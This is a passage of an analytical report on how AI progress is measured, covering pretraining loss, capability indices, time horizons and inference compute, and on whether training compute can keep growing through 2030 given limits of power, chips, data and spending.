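A loss of zero would mean perfect prediction, but no model can reach it. The more useful starting point is the floor, the loss that would remain after unlimited training. Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki concedes nobody knows where the floor is. He expects progress on the measure to slow as models approach it, while each small improvement comes to represent a larger increase in ability.

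Any estimate of compute from loss depends heavily on the assumed floor. The table shows how much extra compute the fall in loss from 0.99 to 0.76 would represent under Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent.

| Assumed floor | Removable loss, GPT-3.5 | Removable loss at 0.76 | Cut | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 23% | 6× |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 47% | 62× |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 59% | 330× |
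| 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 68% | 1,600× |

For example, with a floor of 0.6, the removable loss fell by a factor of 0.39 ÷ 0.16 = 2.44, and 2.44^(1 ÷ 0.154) is about 330.

GPT-4.5's results show that even the exponent may be wrong for these data. Outside estimates put its compute at 6 to 26 times GPT-4's, which should have cut the removable loss by 23% to 39%. The loss actually fell by 0.034, from 0.91 to 0.876. If that was 23% to 39% of GPT-4's removable loss, the floor would be between 0.76 and 0.82. But OpenAI already has a model at about 0.76 and expects to go well below that. Either the exponent, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to ordinary text, does not apply to OpenAI's code, or GPT-4.5 improved less than its compute should have allowed.

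Comparing losses between companies is harder still, because loss is an average per token and companies divide text into tokens differently. If a tokenizer makes each token 10% longer, each token is harder to predict, so the loss rises by 10% even though the model predicts the whole text equally well. That increase is larger than the gap in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Dividing the loss by the average number of bytes per token removes this effect.

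Microsoft could compare its model's loss directly with OpenAI's because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had access to OpenAI's test data. Its MAI-2 Base model had a loss of 0.819, which Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said was in the same ballpark as that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Other companies do not have that test set, so their loss curves can show their own progress but not which company is ahead.

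### The steep fall since early 2026

METR's analysts fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses. From 2022 the loss fell by 0.022 a year, and from February 2026 it fell by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times faster. The 7.1 figure is a ratio between two slopes on a scale whose relation to ability is unknown, so it does not mean that OpenAI's models were becoming more capable seven times as fast.

The ratio is large partly because the earlier slope was shallow. GPT-4o had a loss of about 0.904, hardly better than GPT-4. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI then reused it for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so several successive releases added points to the chart without new pretraining. GPT-4.5 was the exception. From ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, OpenAI's lowest loss fell by 0.114, or 0.05 a year, and the recent pace is only about three times that. But the lowest loss then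 barely changed for more than a year, since GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5 in April 2026. If the earlier period is extended to that date, the recent fall is nearly five times as fast.

According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to AI doing some of the work. It adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. The disclosed hardware fits the emphasis on investment, because OpenAI went from reusing GPT-4o to training GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's newer chips. The losses alone cannot show how much of the improvement came from larger runs, better methods or better data.

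The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. The test data are code, and developers have been training newer models on more code. A model can get better at predicting code without getting better at predicting other text, so the chart might exaggerate general progress. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

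OpenAI's switch to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o might also have distorted the curve, since it is unclear whether the chart corrects for it. If the new tokens are longer on this code and OpenAI made no correction, GPT-4o's loss looks too high next to GPT-4's. Progress in 2024 would then have been faster than the chart shows, and the later acceleration smaller. Measuring loss per byte on several kinds of text would resolve both doubts.

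### What an ECI point is worth

The ECI scores finished models on their benchmark results, which avoids the problem with measuring text prediction. Epoch AI calculates it with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of tests and the ability of test-takers at the same time. A model that does well on hard benchmarks gets a high score even if it wasn't tested on easy ones, so the ECI can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

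The ECI scale has no natural zero, so ratios between scores are meaningless, just as 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but could have chosen any two numbers. On this scale, o3's score of 147.1 is 7% higher than GPT-4.5's 137.6. If Epoch AI had instead set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0 and GPT-5 at 100, the same models would score 85 and 38, and o3 would appear 2.2 times as capable.

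Differences in points mean more than ratios, but they still depend on the statistical model, in which equal gains in points multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. If a certain gain triples the odds, an AI model that succeeds on 25% of a benchmark's questions would rise to 50% after one such gain, 75% after two, and 90% after three. These gains are equal in points, but a user might value them very differently.

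Small gaps are also uncertain. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, above GPT-5.5 Pro's previous record of 161.7, but the 90% intervals extended about three points either way, so the order of the two could easily be wrong.

The trend is clear over longer periods. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, while the best score among non-reasoning models rose 6 points a year. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, several points above the trend line of 14 points a year.

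Epoch AI found that growth in the ECI sped up by about 90% in April 2024, and growth in time horizons by about 40% that October. Both accelerations roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and greater use of RL. In a separate analysis of four measures, Epoch AI found no acceleration on one, WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. Progress may therefore have sped up more on some kinds of work than on others, and the evidence is strongest for programming and mathematics.

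### How o3 beat a model with a lower loss

Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, argued in December 2026 that loss alone is a poor measure of how capable a model is. He used the example of GPT-4.5, which would have been far better than o3 if pretraining loss determined capability. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI, which adds hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Those scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, so the table gives both.

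| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's ECI | Epoch AI's ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |

o3 was 12 points ahead of GPT-4.5 on Anthropic's index and more than 9 ahead on Epoch AI's, despite its worse loss. A rule that stopped development at a loss of 0.88 would have caught GPT-4.5 and let o3 through. Anthropic's own models show the same pattern. Three successive Claude Sonnet models, versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

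The difference comes largely from RL. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text, including its mistakes, while RL strengthens whatever led to correct answers, such as breaking a problem into parts, checking a result or starting again after an error. RL can only reward successes that occur, so the model needs some of these abilities already, which is one reason a better pretrained model is still valuable.

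Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the improvement because OpenAI measures it on the base model, before RL. The model also has to predict the next token immediately, without reasoning first. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning in steps lets a model do much more, even though it doesn't reduce the model's perplexity.

GPT-4.5 was a clear improvement on the models before it. It scored about 9 points above GPT-4o on Epoch AI's index and more than 11 above GPT-4. Its reputation suffered because other models offered more for less compute. Transformer reports that it was widely seen as disappointing, and that Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. Yet GPT-4.5 scores about 3 points higher than Claude 3.6 Sonnet on the same index. A single score for general capability can hide a weakness in the work customers care about most.

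Comparing GPT-4.5 with o3 is also not a fair test of pretraining against RL, because o3 had both, and much more RL than GPT-4.5. A fairer test would apply the same RL to two pretrained models with different losses, but nobody has published one for models of this size. The figures therefore show that higher capability doesn't require a lower loss, but they don't show that lowering the loss has stopped being useful.

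### Progress at a fixed loss

The best estimate of how much models improve without better pretraining comes from models that anyone can download. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the base-model losses of 19 such reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov then fitted an equation of the form

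ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

The estimate of c, the yearly gain for models with equal loss, was 6.9 points, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models were improving by 13.3 points a year in total, so the gain at equal loss was 52% of the overall pace (6.9 ÷ 13.3), with an interval from 35% to 75%.

Ivanov also tested Ord's objection by measuring loss on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended, and adjusting for differences between tokenizers. The choice of text made little difference to the result. This makes it less likely that code is a misleading test in general, but it could still be misleading in OpenAI's chart, since Ivanov had no OpenAI models to measure.

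Nineteen models are a small sample, and some of the gain at fixed loss may come from distilling stronger closed models, which improves the finished model but not its base model. The leading companies cannot do this, so their gains at fixed loss could be smaller, though they could also be larger if those companies spend more on RL. Ivanov thinks it is far from certain that the result applies to them.

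If a limit on pretraining loss did apply, it would at most halve the speed of progress. Developers might also evade it. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to tokens that do occur.

### Time horizons

Time horizons are the most popular way to say that a model is several times better. METR has people and models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, and measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate is 50%. Unlike an ECI score, a time horizon can literally double, such as from two hours to four.

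| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, which is 7.5 doublings, or one every 4.7 months. Opus 4.6's horizon is very uncertain because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving too few failures to show where its limit was. Lee reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The doubling time since GPT-4 would be 5.6 months at the low end of that interval and 3.5 months at the high end.

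The same error makes the estimate unreliable over a short period. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, six months apart, the central figures give a doubling time of 3 months, but the interval runs from 1.3 to 8 months.

METR later added harder tasks. In November 2026 it reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a pace of tenfold growth a year, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

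A model can have a horizon ten times as long without having ten times the ability. Some long tasks consist of many easy steps, so a model that makes slightly fewer errors per step can finish much longer tasks. Suppose a task has one step per minute and any error makes it fail. A model that gets 99% of steps right succeeds half the time on 69-minute tasks, since 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5. A model that gets 99.9% right succeeds half the time on 693-minute tasks. The error rate fell tenfold and the horizon grew tenfold, but reliability per step rose by less than one percentage point. This is a simplification, since real models can often notice and correct their errors, but it shows how a tenfold gain on one scale can be a small one on another.

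The tasks are also better defined than most jobs. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut problems that software can mark, and that internal data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work. He writes that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolating METR's chart would predict. An 80% horizon is always shorter than a 50% one, so their levels should not be compared directly, but the difference in growth is harder to dismiss. A forecast that "AI will do month-long tasks" is safest when it specifies the kind of task and the success rate.

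### More compute for each answer

Developers can also raise capability without further training by letting a model work for longer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured this by giving models increasingly high token limits per task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes using the extra tokens either for one long attempt, in which the model has room to explore and correct its mistakes, or for several separate attempts.

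Separate attempts help most when something can check the answers. A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. If a program can test each solution, the user gets a working answer 89% of the time, but without a test the user may not know which of the ten answers to trust.

AISI's results fit this explanation. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks. In AISI's own cybersecurity tests, models solved around 8% of tasks only with 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks needed up to 50 million. But on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual limit, probably because it had no good way to check its work.

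Longer tasks generally need more tokens. AISI estimates that one of its simulated network attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. A low limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first and makes a model's time horizon look shorter than it is. For the best models, using twenty times the inference compute, by raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, lengthened the horizon on cybersecurity tasks sevenfold, from about 2 hours to 14, with no change to the models. AISI uses an 80% success rate, so these figures are not comparable with METR's.

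In absolute terms, the extra compute was small. At 2 operations per parameter for each token, 50 million tokens from a model with 100 billion active parameters take

2 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10⁷ = 10¹⁹ FLOP

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses as much compute as ten million answers of 10¹⁹ FLOP each. Generating longer answers to a few hard problems can therefore take much less compute than training a better model, but this advantage shrinks if millions of people want the longer answers.

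The token limit also affects how fast models appear to improve, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in cybersecurity horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at the lower limit. If that rate applied to these models, raising the limit would shorten the doubling time to 2.9 months, and measured growth would be 17× a year instead of 6×.

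The averages conceal some steps backwards. On 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set, newer models did worse than their predecessors.

### The cost of a fixed result

Cost is the remaining yardstick with a true zero. If solving a certain set of programming problems cost $100 last year and costs $10 now, it is ten times cheaper, whatever one thinks about the nature of intelligence. The calculation has to include failed attempts. When failures are easy to recognise and repeated attempts are independent:

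cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

Suppose an old model costs $10 per attempt and succeeds 25% of the time, while a new one costs $20 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time. The new model is 3.2 times as likely to succeed on each attempt and costs twice as much to try, but its average cost per success is lower by a factor of 1.6 ($25 instead of $40). An advertiser could accurately cite the 3.2, and a critic could accurately cite the doubled price.

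A fall in cost can come from better algorithms, cheaper chips or a smaller profit margin, so it is a poor measure of any one of them. It also can't be calculated for the results that attract the most attention, where a model solves a problem that no earlier model could solve at any price, because there is no earlier cost to compare. For example, models limited to 10 million tokens never completed AISI's 20-hour network attack, so they have no cost per success. Once a model can do a task, changes in cost show how quickly the ability becomes affordable, which strongly affects how many people will use it.

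## Projecting compute to 2030

To project training compute, a forecaster extends the trend to the target year, then estimates the chips, power, money, data and time that a training run of that size would need. If any of these would fall short, the forecaster lowers the projection to the largest run that all five allow.

Even the first step of the projection gives a wide range of results. The table extends five trends to mid-2030, using annual growth rates of 5× (measured for 2020 to 2025), 3.5× (the lower case), and 4× (used by Epoch AI in 2024).

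| Starting point | Growth per year | Largest run in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025 | 5× | 1.6 × 10³⁰ |
| Grok 4 | 3.5× | 2.6 × 10²⁹ |
| GPT-6 Astra, 0.8 to 1.8 × 10²⁷ in September 2026 | 5× | 4 to 8 × 10²⁹ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.5× | 0.9 to 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Largest runs of mid-2024, 5 × 10²⁵ | 4× | 2 × 10²⁹ |

The last row is the main projection from Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), still the most thorough public study of the question. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade.

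### What a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need

Rearranging the hardware formula gives the number of chips. At 8-bit precision and 35% utilisation, one H100 does 1.1 × 10²² FLOP in six months, so the run needs

2 × 10²⁹ ÷ (1.1 × 10²²) ≈ 18 million H100e

That is almost as much compute as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 combined. If the site used GB200s, it would need about 7 million of them and draw 22 gigawatts with cooling. At $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, it would cost about $600 billion.

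Better chips will reduce both figures. If work per watt improves 1.28× a year, as Epoch AI assumed, chips from 2030 would need about 6 GW. If computing power per dollar improves 1.35× to 1.49× a year from late 2026, the cost would fall to between $150 billion and $210 billion.

The Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter implies a model with 41 trillion parameters trained on 800 trillion tokens, about 50 times as many tokens as Llama 3 405B used. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so construction for a training run in mid-2030 would have to begin by early 2028.

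### Epoch AI's limits

| Limit | Expected by 2030 | Largest run it allows, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power for one run across many US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips for one run | 100 million H100e (20 to 400 million) | 9 × 10²⁹ (10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰) |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
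| Delays within the cluster | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

**Power.** Epoch AI expected US data centres to grow from about 40 GW of capacity to 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary computing would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the leading company had a third of that and put 80% of its share into one run, it could use

30 × 0.33 × 0.8 ≈ 8 GW

which is slightly more than the 6 GW needed. The researchers judged that power would probably be the first limit, because new transmission lines typically take about ten years and new power plants wait about five for a grid connection.

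Chip production was limited mainly by packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and by the supply of fast memory. Making the processors was less of a constraint, since the H100s expected in 2024 needed only about 5% of the suitable production capacity at TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips. Based on the packaging and memory limits, Epoch AI expected chip production to grow 30% to 100% a year.

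**Data** is the least certain limit. The indexed web holds roughly 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, enough for a training run of 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter. Images and video might each add about as much again, though nobody knows how much they help a model to reason. Synthetic data could add more, but Epoch AI estimates that generating it could take as much compute as the training itself. In that case, a company with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP available could use only half of it to train the model.

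**Delays within the cluster** also limit the size of a training run. A model has to finish one batch of data before it starts the next, and each layer has to wait for the one before it. Passing a batch through one layer and back takes at least 110 millionths of a second on current hardware. A model with 1,000 layers would therefore need at least 0.11 seconds per batch, however many chips the developer had. In nine months it could process at most about 215 million batches. With 60 million tokens in each, that is 1.3 × 10¹⁶ tokens, enough for a run of about 5 × 10³¹ FLOP. Slower links between servers lower this limit, but it is still far above the others.

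A projection has to satisfy all these limits at once, so it is more likely to fail than if it faced only one of them. If four independent limits each had a 20% chance of stopping a run, the chance that at least one would stop it would be 1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%. The real limits are partly linked, since a company that can pay for more chips can usually pay for more power, so the combined risk is lower than it would be if they were independent.

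### How the assumptions look in late 2026

AI companies have obtained power faster than the study assumed. Its central estimate had AI data centres in North America growing from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to 30 GW in 2030, or 47% a year. At that rate, they would reach 9.5 GW at the end of 2026. In May 2026, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 GW by then. Those forecasts may include cloud companies' chips that serve the two companies' models. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026) excludes those chips and estimates 3 to 4 GW each, which together would still be most of the 9.5 GW. OpenAI's target for 2030 is roughly 30 GW, as much as the study's central estimate for all AI data centres in North America.

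Single sites are also ahead of schedule. Colossus 2 passed 1 GW in 2026, the low end of the study's range of 1 to 5 GW, and companies have announced plans for sites of 5 GW or more.

The computing power of chips sold has grown 2.5× a year, which is within the expected range. Chips get 44% faster each year, so production growth of 30% to 100% would make the total grow 1.9× to 2.9× a year. Google's supply has grown especially fast. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which helps Google design and make its TPUs, shipped chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. That was twice the previous quarter's total and more than all the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

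The share of compute used in one run looks like the worst assumption. Epoch AI expected the largest run to use about 26% of the available chips, with a range of 16% to 40%. GPT-6 Astra's 100,000 chips amount to 253,000 H100 equivalents, or 1.3% of what the world had bought by the end of 2025. A larger secret run may exist, but it would have to be 20 times as large to match the 26% estimate. Companies have used most of their compute for inference, experiments and other models.

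### Ten gigawatts across 23 sites

If no single place can supply enough power, a developer can divide the run between several. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works through an example with 10 GW. At about 2.7 kilowatts per chip including cooling, that supports 3.7 million GB200s:

3.7 × 10⁶ × 5 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2 × 10²² FLOP/s at 8 bits

2 × 10²² × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds × 0.3 ≈ 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days

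This would be 100 times the training compute of Grok 4. Training compute would reach that level in early 2029 if it grew 5× a year from GPT-6 Astra's total of about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and in autumn 2029 if it grew 3.5× a year.

The hypothetical cluster has 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by a 4,800-kilometre fibre network. Each site is beside a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. Every site holds a copy of the model and processes part of each batch. The sites then exchange their proposed adjustments, combine them and update all the copies before starting the next batch.

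To see whether the exchange would be fast enough, Epoch AI imagines a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, that trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, there are 1.8 million batches, so each may take 4.8 seconds if the run is to finish in 100 days. Sending 16 bits for each parameter over links of 6 petabits (6 × 10¹⁵ bits) a second takes

72 × 10¹² × 16 ÷ (6 × 10¹⁵) = 0.19 seconds

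and the signal needs another 0.024 seconds to travel the length of the network. Over the whole run, these exchanges add less than five days even if the chips do nothing in the meantime.

Each link would carry 30 times as much data as a large transatlantic cable. The whole network would cost about $410 million, compared with about $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the server racks.

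The cost of the practical problems is harder to estimate. The operators of those plants may not want to sell, the fibre has to cross many states, and more connections mean more failures. A single campus also lets the developer adopt a training method that needs more communication. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build the largest campuses they can and to spread training over many sites mainly when it needs more than 10 GW. Reinforcement learning (RL) suits scattered sites better than pretraining does, because each site can generate attempts separately.

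Given this example, a shortage of very large sites is unlikely to stop the trend by itself, but the example gives no reason to expect a larger total supply of power or chips.

### When a longer run stops paying

The largest runs have been getting 1.4× longer each year. A developer who wants a model by a certain date gets more computing time by starting earlier, but has to commit to older chips and methods. Suppose algorithms become 3× as efficient each year and computing power per dollar grows 1.35×. Together they improve 4.05× a year, so a run of L years yields effective compute in proportion to

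L × 4.05^−L

This is highest when L = 1 ÷ ln 4.05 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI gets the same figure, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If Epoch AI's trend continues, the largest runs would reach that length around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

The best length for a training run depends on how fast algorithms improve. If they improve 10× a year instead of 3×, the best length falls to 4.6 months. GPT-6 Astra reportedly trained for 90 to 120 days, about half the run length that the trend implies for late 2026. If that report is right, OpenAI either saw little benefit in a longer run or wanted the chips for something else.

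If training runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would drop from 5× a year to about 3.6×. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, but they would then reach the limits of supply sooner.

### Can chip sales keep up?

OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their compute faster than the world total has grown, which they can keep doing only while there are other users whose share they can take. According to Epoch AI, the two companies had 15% to 20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most compute together probably had less than half. The price of renting a chip rose about 30% in early 2026, which suggests that the market is already tight.

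Once the leading companies can no longer grow by taking a larger share of the world's chips, their growth depends on total chip production, and therefore on total spending. The table starts with the 13 million H100e that the world bought in 2025 and assumes sales keep growing at the current 2.5× a year. It also assumes that chip performance per dollar keeps improving 1.49× a year, the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2023, so spending has to grow 2.5 ÷ 1.49 = 1.7× a year. The table sets 2026 spending at $1 trillion, the yearly rate that AI investment is approaching.

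| Year | H100e sold in the year | Total sold so far | Yearly spending | Total sold if spending is flat after 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13 million | 20 million | – | 20 million |
| 2026 | 33 million | 53 million | $1.0 trillion | 53 million |
| 2027 | 83 million | 140 million | $1.7 trillion | 140 million |
| 2028 | 210 million | 340 million | $2.8 trillion | 260 million |
| 2029 | 520 million | 870 million | $4.7 trillion | 450 million |

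Spending of $4.7 trillion would be more than 4% of current annual world GDP. For total compute to grow 4× a year, as OpenAI's has, spending would have to rise even faster, by 4 ÷ 1.49 = 2.7× a year, from $1 trillion in 2026 to about $19 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. The cloud companies paying for most of the construction already spend most of their operating profits on it.

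But compute would keep growing even if spending stayed flat. In the last column, the world's stock rises 1.9× in 2028 and 1.7× in 2029, because each year's purchases add to the earlier ones and the new chips are better.

The next table converts the two totals for the end of 2029 into a 2030 training run that lasts six months at 8-bit precision and 35% utilisation.

| Share of the world's chips in one run | Sales keep growing 2.5× | Spending flat after 2027 |
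|---|---|---|
| 26%, as assumed in 2024 | 2.5 × 10³⁰ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 5%, or a third of a company that owns 15% | 4.8 × 10²⁹ | 2.5 × 10²⁹ |
| 1.3%, as for GPT-6 Astra | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 6 × 10²⁸ |

The share changes the answer by a factor of 20, while the choice between the two spending paths changes it by a factor of only two. Even with flat spending, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be possible if a company were willing to put several percent of the world's AI chips into it. Such a run would be hard to justify if inference and experiments kept earning more, as they seem to have done in 2025 and 2026.

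### Nesov's case for a slowdown

Vladimir Nesov had made a similar argument about money a year earlier, in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025). The largest training systems had been getting 3.55× faster each year since 2022, and their cost was rising 2.35× a year. The Abilene site would cost $22 billion to $28 billion. At that rate of growth, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought the 2028 system was just about plausible, but the 2030 one was not unless AI had become a transformative commercial success.

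When budgets stop growing, training systems get faster only through improvements in performance per dollar, at about 1.4× a year. From 2022 to 2028, they would have become about 2,000 times as fast. At 1.4× a year, another 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years.

One commenter objected that the slowdown would be milder, because chip factories would keep expanding and Nvidia would have to cut its profit margin if demand weakened. With production growing 1.3× and chips improving 1.2× a year, compute would grow 1.56× a year, still far below today's rate, and the second factor of 2,000 would take 17 years instead of 22. Nesov replied that removing avoidable margins could cut the cost of a system by at most about 60%, a one-time saving worth less than three years of progress.

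The newer projection goes year by year. It covers pretraining only, for three months at 8 bits and 40% utilisation.

| Year of model | Power for pretraining | Pretraining FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 GW | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 2027 | 1 GW | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028 | 3 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| 2029 | 5 GW | 8 × 10²⁸ |
| 2030 | 7 GW | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| 2031 | 11 GW | 2.2 × 10²⁹ |

Growth averages 3.9× a year until 2029 and 1.7× after that. Running the 2030 cluster for six months instead of three would give 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's projection from 2024. Nesov assumes that a leading company will have 10 GW at the end of 2027 and 40 GW at the end of 2030. OpenAI's plans are similar for 2027 but lower for 2030, so the last rows may be a little high.

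Data runs short sooner in this projection. Mixtures of experts do best with more training text per active parameter than ordinary models, and Nesov expects the ratio to reach 240 tokens per active parameter. The 2031 model would then need about 3,000 trillion tokens, 15 times the 200 trillion distinct tokens that Nesov thinks are available. The suggested remedy is to split this factor of 15 equally, making the model √15 ≈ 3.9 times as large and training it on the same data 3.9 times. This uses all the compute, but less efficiently, and nobody has published a test near that size.

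### Can revenue pay for it?

The argument for continued growth is that AI already earns much more than sceptics expected. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly near $45 billion by May, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the year before. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest stock market debut on record.

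Spread over five years, the $140 billion system would cost $28 billion a year, less than the nearly $40 billion a year that Anthropic was spending on compute in the third quarter of 2026. A $770 billion system would cost $154 billion a year, about four times that spending. Anthropic could reach that level in one or two years at its recent growth rate, but it also has to pay for inference, staff and research.

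The world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year, so Epoch AI argued in 2024 that investing trillions would make sense if AI could do even a modest part of their work. But companies have to order chips and buildings before they know what the resulting models will earn, and lenders may stop funding them before the revenue arrives. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projected that growth would continue through the decade, but listed a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons it might not.

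Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue that time horizons, a measure of AI capabilities, grow in proportion to compute, so a slowdown in compute growth would also slow the growth of time horizons.

### Waiting for buildings and factories

Larger projects also take longer to turn money into computing power. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives rough figures for this delay.

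| Investment in compute | What the company waits for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million to $1 billion | Delivery of chips | 0.5 years |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

If investors want to see results from one step before paying for the next, longer waits mean slower growth. The essay's best guess is that each tenfold increase adds about a year to the wait. If the trend at the time had continued, OpenAI's stock of compute would have been worth a trillion dollars around 2030, but the delays push that back to about 2035.

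The size of the effect is uncertain even within the essay, which elsewhere implies eight months per tenfold increase and says it could be four. Investors have also waited less than the argument assumes. The essay put the growth of OpenAI's compute spending at 2.2× a year, but that spending was set to triple in 2026. Companies can also shorten some waits, as xAI did by building the first Colossus in 122 days.

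The delays make near-term forecasts easier. A gigawatt site that will be running in 2028 generally needs to be under construction by now, so forecasters can look for it.

### Hyperion

Meta's Hyperion, in Richland Parish, Louisiana, is a good test for 2028. Epoch AI expects it to reach 3.7 million H100e by January of that year, 2.5 times the size of Colossus 2 in November 2026. If Meta used all of it for 100 days, at 8 bits and 35% utilisation, it could do

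3.7 × 10⁶ × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP

With the same eight-month delay as GPT-6 Astra, the model would come out around September 2028. Extending the trend from Grok 4 to that date gives 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP at 5× a year and 2.7 × 10²⁸ at 3.5×. Even a run using all of Hyperion would fall short of the 5× trend by a factor of almost four. To stay on that trend, a developer would need a longer run, several linked sites, lower precision or a larger site that outsiders have not identified.

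Power supply is the main source of uncertainty about the date. Entergy, the local utility, has approval for three gas plants of 754 MW each, or 2.3 GW total, and wants to build seven more, according to The Lens' *As Entergy pushes to fast-track 10 new gas plants for Meta* (2026). With GB200-class chips, 3.7 million H100e would need about 4.4 GW, including cooling. Nesov's figures imply about 2.0 GW with Rubin, Nvidia's next generation. The three approved plants would therefore be enough only if Rubin supplied most of the computing power.

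The site's gas generation may not be ready in time either. Ynet's *מטא הגיעה לעיירה שכוחת אל כדי להפוך אותה לאימפריה* reported in September that it was due by the end of 2028 and the data centre by 2030. The 2030 date may refer to the complete campus and January 2028 to an earlier stage. But Meta would still need power from the existing grid or temporary generators to run 3.7 million H100e by January 2028.

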